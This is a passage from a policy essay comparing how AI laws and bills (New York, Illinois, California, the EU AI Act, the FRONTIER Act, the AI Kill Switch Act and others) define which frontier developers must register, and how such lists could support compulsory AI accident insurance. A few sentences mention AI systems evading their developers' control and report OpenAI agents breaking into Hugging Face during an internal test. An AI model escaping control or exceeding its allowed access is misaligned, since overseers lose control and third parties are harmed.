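Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary losses, such as bad advice from a customer-service system, where insurers can learn from frequent claims. Their argument is much weaker for an accident whose losses exceed the capacity of the whole market. The two kinds of loss need different treatment, which favours Trout's narrow mandate over Stetler's industry pool for recurring losses.

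### Which proposals need a list

Several of these plans avoid the word "licence" but would need something that does part of its work.

| Proposal | Who joins, and how | Who pays | What the government must have in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Developers above the threshold, automatically once harm occurs | The developer | Courts |
| Trout (2024) | Frontier developers, by compulsion | Developers, through premiums | A list and a penalty for being uninsured |
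| Trout (2025) | A few major developers, by compulsion | Developers, through one insurer or mutual | The same, with a way to challenge a refusal |
| Stetler | Frontier developers, by compulsion | Insurers, an industry pool and federal reinsurance | A list and someone to apply eligibility criteria |
| Friedman | Frontier companies, by compulsion | The responsible company, then its rivals | A list with each company's risk data |
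| Trout, Kvist and Dattani | Companies that agree to form a mutual | The members | Nothing, unless membership is compulsory |
| CSIS | Developers or their insurers, depending on the model it follows | Insurers, the industry, then the government | A list of whichever group must contribute |

Stetler's plan comes closest to licensing, although Stetler says it avoids it. The plan relies on adaptive eligibility criteria, which are conditions for cover that can change as the technology does. If insurance is mandatory and a developer that fails the criteria must stop, it has effectively lost a licence. If the developer can instead continue and pay a fine, insurance is in practice optional for any company that can afford the fine. Congress would have to choose between stopping uninsured developers and fining them, and that choice matters more than whether the plan is called licensing.

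Friedman's model depends on a licence in a less obvious way. He bases it on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Their members are state-licensed insurers, which must belong to do business in the state. He lists membership among the design questions still to settle for AI. A register would probably be enough for this purpose if it required companies to report their computing power and revenue every year and to prove that they could pay their share. This information would have to be collected before any company failed.

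A register backed by letters of credit would probably be enough for the industry layer in the CSIS plan, as long as a court or the cloud companies could cut off a developer without coverage.

An essay by aashishreddy suggests a way to make the list easier to write. It argues that AI rules should apply to companies, as nuclear rules apply to licensed operators, rather than to models above a computing threshold, because an insurer could then assess how the whole company tests, monitors and releases its systems. This would also deal with models trained just below a threshold. But Congress would still need a test to decide which companies the rules cover, and the nuclear pool charges its members per reactor.

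## AI laws and bills as a list of members

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted tests for identifying the largest AI developers, and members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups have proposed others. These tests mostly determine who must publish safety plans, report incidents or keep a way to shut a system down. None determines who pays accident victims, but Congress could use one for a coverage scheme if it identifies the right companies before an accident.

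The choice of test matters a great deal, as four imaginary companies show. Assume their figures have been steady for three years.

- A big lab earns $30 billion a year and spends $20 billion a year on AI development.
- A research lab earns $300 million a year and spends $1.5 billion.
- An open-weight developer based abroad publishes its models for free. It earns $10 million a year, hardly any of it in the United States, and spends $400 million, including $150 million on training runs.
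- A start-up earns $5 million a year from an industrial control system, which it built by fine-tuning the open-weight developer's model.

The two labs and the open-weight developer have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations. The start-up's fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of that.

### State filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the lightest of these laws. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Every developer of such a model must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California has no register, but its emergency services office could assemble a rough list from the risk summaries that large developers must send it. That list would omit any developer that sent nothing.

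New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come closer to a membership list. Both require large frontier developers to file up-to-date information about their ownership and business with a state agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also requires independent audits. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million in either state, compared with $1 million per violation in California. WXXI News and the legal publisher Mondaq report that New York's registration duty began in November 2026 and that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor had not signed SB 315 when the Forum made its comparison, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, now counts three states with such laws.

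The ownership filings would be useful to an insurance scheme because they show which parent company owns a developer. New York's register would also be convenient because the office that keeps it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's insurers. But the Forum's comparison mentions no insurance requirement in any of the three laws.

Only the big lab would have to file. The research lab has trained an equally large model and spends five times its revenue on development, but it earns too little to have to file. The open-weight developer is exempt for the same reason. Both still have to report incidents, so the states would hear from them only after something had gone wrong.

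A state also depends on developers to count their own computing power, since only the developer and its cloud company know how large a training run was.

### The European notification

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. Its threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations used in training, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

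Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it can add a model whose provider has not notified it. It can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as how many businesses use it. A coverage scheme would need the same power because the developers most likely to avoid registering may also be the most likely to be uninsured.

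Both labs and the open-weight developer would have to notify the Commission if their models were available in Europe, but the start-up would not. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The European list consists of models, which suits a scheme that covers harm from a particular model, as the nuclear scheme covers harm from a particular reactor. But the AI Act does not require the companies behind those models to insure them. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue, but withdrew it in 2025.

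### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a national register of large frontier developers. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement would give the developer's names, its US offices, its main owners and three contacts. The developer would renew it every year, or sooner if it sold a frontier model. The Commerce Department would publish the list.

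The bill bans operating without registration, which is almost a licensing requirement. But it gives the department no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement is only to register.

The bill sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations by their finances over the previous three years, including those of their affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
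|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The research lab would have to register because it earned $900 million and spent $4.5 billion over three years. It would not have had to under the sponsors' June draft a month earlier, which set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June threshold would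 cover.

The open-weight developer has spent $1.2 billion over three years but earned only $30 million, so it would not register. Another $7 million a year in revenue, from anywhere in the world, would put it on the list. A developer could therefore stay off the list by giving its models away, however capable they are.

Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on one ambiguous sentence in the bill, which counts the computing power of the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the start-up inherits the original developer's 2 × 10²⁶ operations, its fine-tuned version is a frontier model and it must publish reports. I doubt the sponsors meant that, and they more likely wanted to stop a developer from splitting one long training run into several short ones. The start-up would be too small to have to register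 under either reading.

Two other definitions would cause trouble if Congress used this register for insurance. Read literally, "affiliate" covers companies linked through an intermediary but not a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which looks like a drafting error. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a company that bought a finished model from a bankrupt lab might be responsible for running it without being on the register.

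The penalty for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The same section allows fines of up to $1 million a day for violations in general and lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which is a more serious threat than the fines to a company that spends billions.

Commerce could also suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding, according to the July bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The summary mentions no insurance, compensation fund or limit on liability. The June draft, however, made verifiers immune from claims over models they had audited, which would remove one of their few reasons to be strict.

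The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would be a poor trigger for coverage. It requires more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, and the chemical-plant accident could easily be that large. But the model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight to commit a cyberattack or something like a violent crime, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A control system that overrides pressure limits might count as evading the user's control, but an insurer facing a $4 billion claim would say it had merely malfunctioned.

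On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. The bill text had not been published by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The original bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

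### Powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill is in the Homeland Security Committee.

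The Act covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Only the big lab would pass this test, and even its newest model might not be covered at first. A model released this spring earned nothing last year, so it could fall outside the Act for its first months on the market unless the department treats it as a continuation of its predecessor.

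Broadband Breakfast points out another gap in the bill. It applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. A coverage scheme with the same limits would have left Hugging Face without a claim on the pool.

Anthropic's draft bill would probably cover more developers. According to Baker Botts, the June framework behind it covers a company with very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research lab is covered because of its research budget, but the open-weight developer meets neither financial threshold.

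Covered developers would publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts describes a register of evaluators, but no register of developers and no insurance requirement. The draft is private, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

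ARI's blueprint would cover nearly everyone who trains a frontier model. It would apply to any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because it has no revenue threshold, it would cover the open-weight developer.

### Charters and older licensing plans

Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter framework, released on 1 October, is the strictest of the current proposals. It would require companies to get approval to operate, make executives certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and let federal inspectors order a shutdown directly, according to Broadband Breakfast. Charter fees would pay for the new authority. Civil penalties would help fund payments to Americans in general, so a fine after the chemical-plant accident would not go specifically to the neighbours.

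Both labs would almost certainly be worth more than $1 billion, so they would need approval from Congress. The start-up would need a charter from the authority if it counts as an AI company, a term the framework doesn't define. It is less clear whether the framework would cover the open-weight developer, because Jayapal refers to companies that want to operate in the United States and the developer has no business there.

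Licensing was a more mainstream idea three years ago. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. It also called for holding AI companies legally liable for harm. By 2025 the two senators had moved to a narrower bill, which would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither proposal has become law.

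The table shows which of the four companies each plan would cover. A plan counts as covering a company if the company would have to file, notify, submit to review or obtain permission because of its size.

| Law or plan | Big lab | Research lab | Open-weight developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Illinois | yes | no | no | no |
| EU AI Act | yes | yes | yes, if available in the EU | no |
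| FRONTIER Act (July) | yes | yes | no | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | yes | no | no | no |
| Anthropic's framework | yes | yes | no | no |
| ARI's blueprint | yes | yes | yes | no |
| National AI Charter | yes | yes | unclear | probably |

It is reasonable for almost every test to exclude the start-up, provided that a member's cover applies to the model it uses. But the start-up uses the open-weight developer's model, so under the FRONTIER Act's test no member's cover would pay for the start-up's accidents. If it had built on the research lab's model instead, the lab would be insured under the FRONTIER Act's test but not under New York's.

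### The incoming Congress

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants his bill passed before then. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. That is too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to support some rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

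Members of the new majority disagree about how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Moran, Don Beyer and George Whitesides lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members.

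In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text, and Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate in January.

Some members of Congress are working on liability separately. Crowell & Moring reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. Victims could sue without a register of developers, but they could recover only what the defendant can pay. Of these ideas, a register of large developers, probably with audits, looks the most likely to become law, and a charter the least likely.

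### The argument over licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to take the licence away. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI now supports compulsory testing.

The best argument for a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that it was fit to operate. The government could refuse if the evidence was poor. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce would have to show that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could keep the model off the market. This difference could decide many cases because so little is known about how these models fail. An agency could also revoke a licence over a pattern of carelessness, without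 waiting for an emergency.

Inspection is a weaker argument for licensing, because the government can inspect companies that it does not license. ARI wants federal examiners inside every covered developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. But a bank also depends on its charter, which probably makes it more cooperative with examiners. In place of a charter, ARI proposes fines, along with emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

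A licence doesn't guarantee a complete list either. The NRC has a complete list of power reactors because nobody can build one unnoticed. A company that trained an AI model in secret would escape a licence as easily as a register, and regulators would mostly have to rely on cloud companies to notice the training.

Opponents worry first about delay, because a developer releases several models a year and a reactor licence can take longer than a model's commercial life. Refusals also hurt customers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued the government when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Supporters can answer that an agency could license the developer once rather than each model. They can add that Washington already delays releases even without a licensing system. ARI complains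 that the administration regularly does so on unspecified criteria, and a statute with published criteria and deadlines might be quicker and fairer.

Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. An agency that licensed them would depend on them for much of its expertise, and it could refuse licenses to their future competitors. A register gives officials less discretion, so there is less to capture, although the companies can still lobby over where the threshold falls.

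In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected capable models to become cheaper to build and so harder to control, and warned that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, raises a milder version of the concern about concentration, defending the choice to tie coverage to research spending because it spares smaller innovators.

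That seems a good reply to fears about licensing the largest developers, since a company that can spend $1.5 billion a year on AI can afford to apply for a licence. It doesn't answer the same fears about Jayapal's plan, which would require start-ups to get a federal charter. For a mid-sized lab, compulsory insurance could be a higher barrier than the licence, because the lab may not be able to buy cover at any price.

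Unstable thresholds are a problem for every plan, with or without a licence. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better training methods also let smaller models match today's largest, so ARI calls computing power an imperfect proxy and wants regulators to move to a definition based on capabilities. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Act for allowing the Commerce Department to raise its thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, the department could not adjust the thresholds to cover them.

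A definition based on capabilities would reflect a model's danger more accurately, but it would work poorly for an insurance pool because insurers need a figure they can look up. Somebody would have to test a model before anyone knew whether its developer was a member, and the White House's benchmark for choosing models is classified.

An agency with few experts would also prefer a high threshold that leaves it only a handful of companies to watch, while a pool would benefit from a lower one that brings in more members. If Commerce raised the threshold to reduce its workload, the remaining members would each pay more, since a $20 billion layer costs six companies $3.3 billion each and 20 companies $1 billion each.

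### Insurance as a condition of registration

Congress could get much of what it wants from a licence by requiring the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement to include proof that the developer carries the required cover, with a guarantee from its parent company. The bill already makes it illegal for a large developer to operate without a current statement, so a developer whose insurance lapsed could not lawfully continue, and a court could order it to stop. Commerce would check the paperwork but would not have to decide whether a model was safe.

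Long-distance trucking in the United States works roughly this way. A haulage company registers with the federal motor carrier agency, and its insurer files proof of cover directly with the agency. The insurer must give the agency 30 days' notice before cancelling, and the agency can withdraw the company's authority to operate.

The system has two known weaknesses. The minimum cover for ordinary freight has been $750,000 since the 1980s because the rule does not adjust it for inflation, and some dangerous companies close and register again under a new name. The FRONTIER Act's statement would make it harder for a privately held AI developer to do the same, because the statement would have to name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of the company or a predecessor in the past five years.

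The fine for being uninsured would have to be much larger than the bill's fine for being unregistered. In the catastrophe-bond example, coverage cost each developer $10 million a year. A developer that expected to pay only $3.65 million a year in fines would save money by going uninsured, and a court order against it might take months. A fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, and almost any developer would buy the insurance.

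Congress would also have to write rules for joining and leaving the list. The bill gives a company 90 days to register after it first qualifies as large, and a model in training could do a great deal of damage in that time. A company running short of money could also drop off the list as its spending fell, while its models were still in use. Reactors stay in the nuclear pool after they shut down, and AI developers would similarly need to stay on the list for as long as anyone could run their models.

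There is still no judgement, before anything goes wrong, of whether the developer is competent. Only the insurer could refuse a developer, and it would do so to protect its own capital. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could help, since they would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. Their reports would go to the Commerce Department, the developer and any state attorneys general who opt in, and Congress could add the insurer. The research lab is large but not very large, so no verifier would report on it, and its insurer would have to rely on a yearly audit of whether the lab had followed its own plan.
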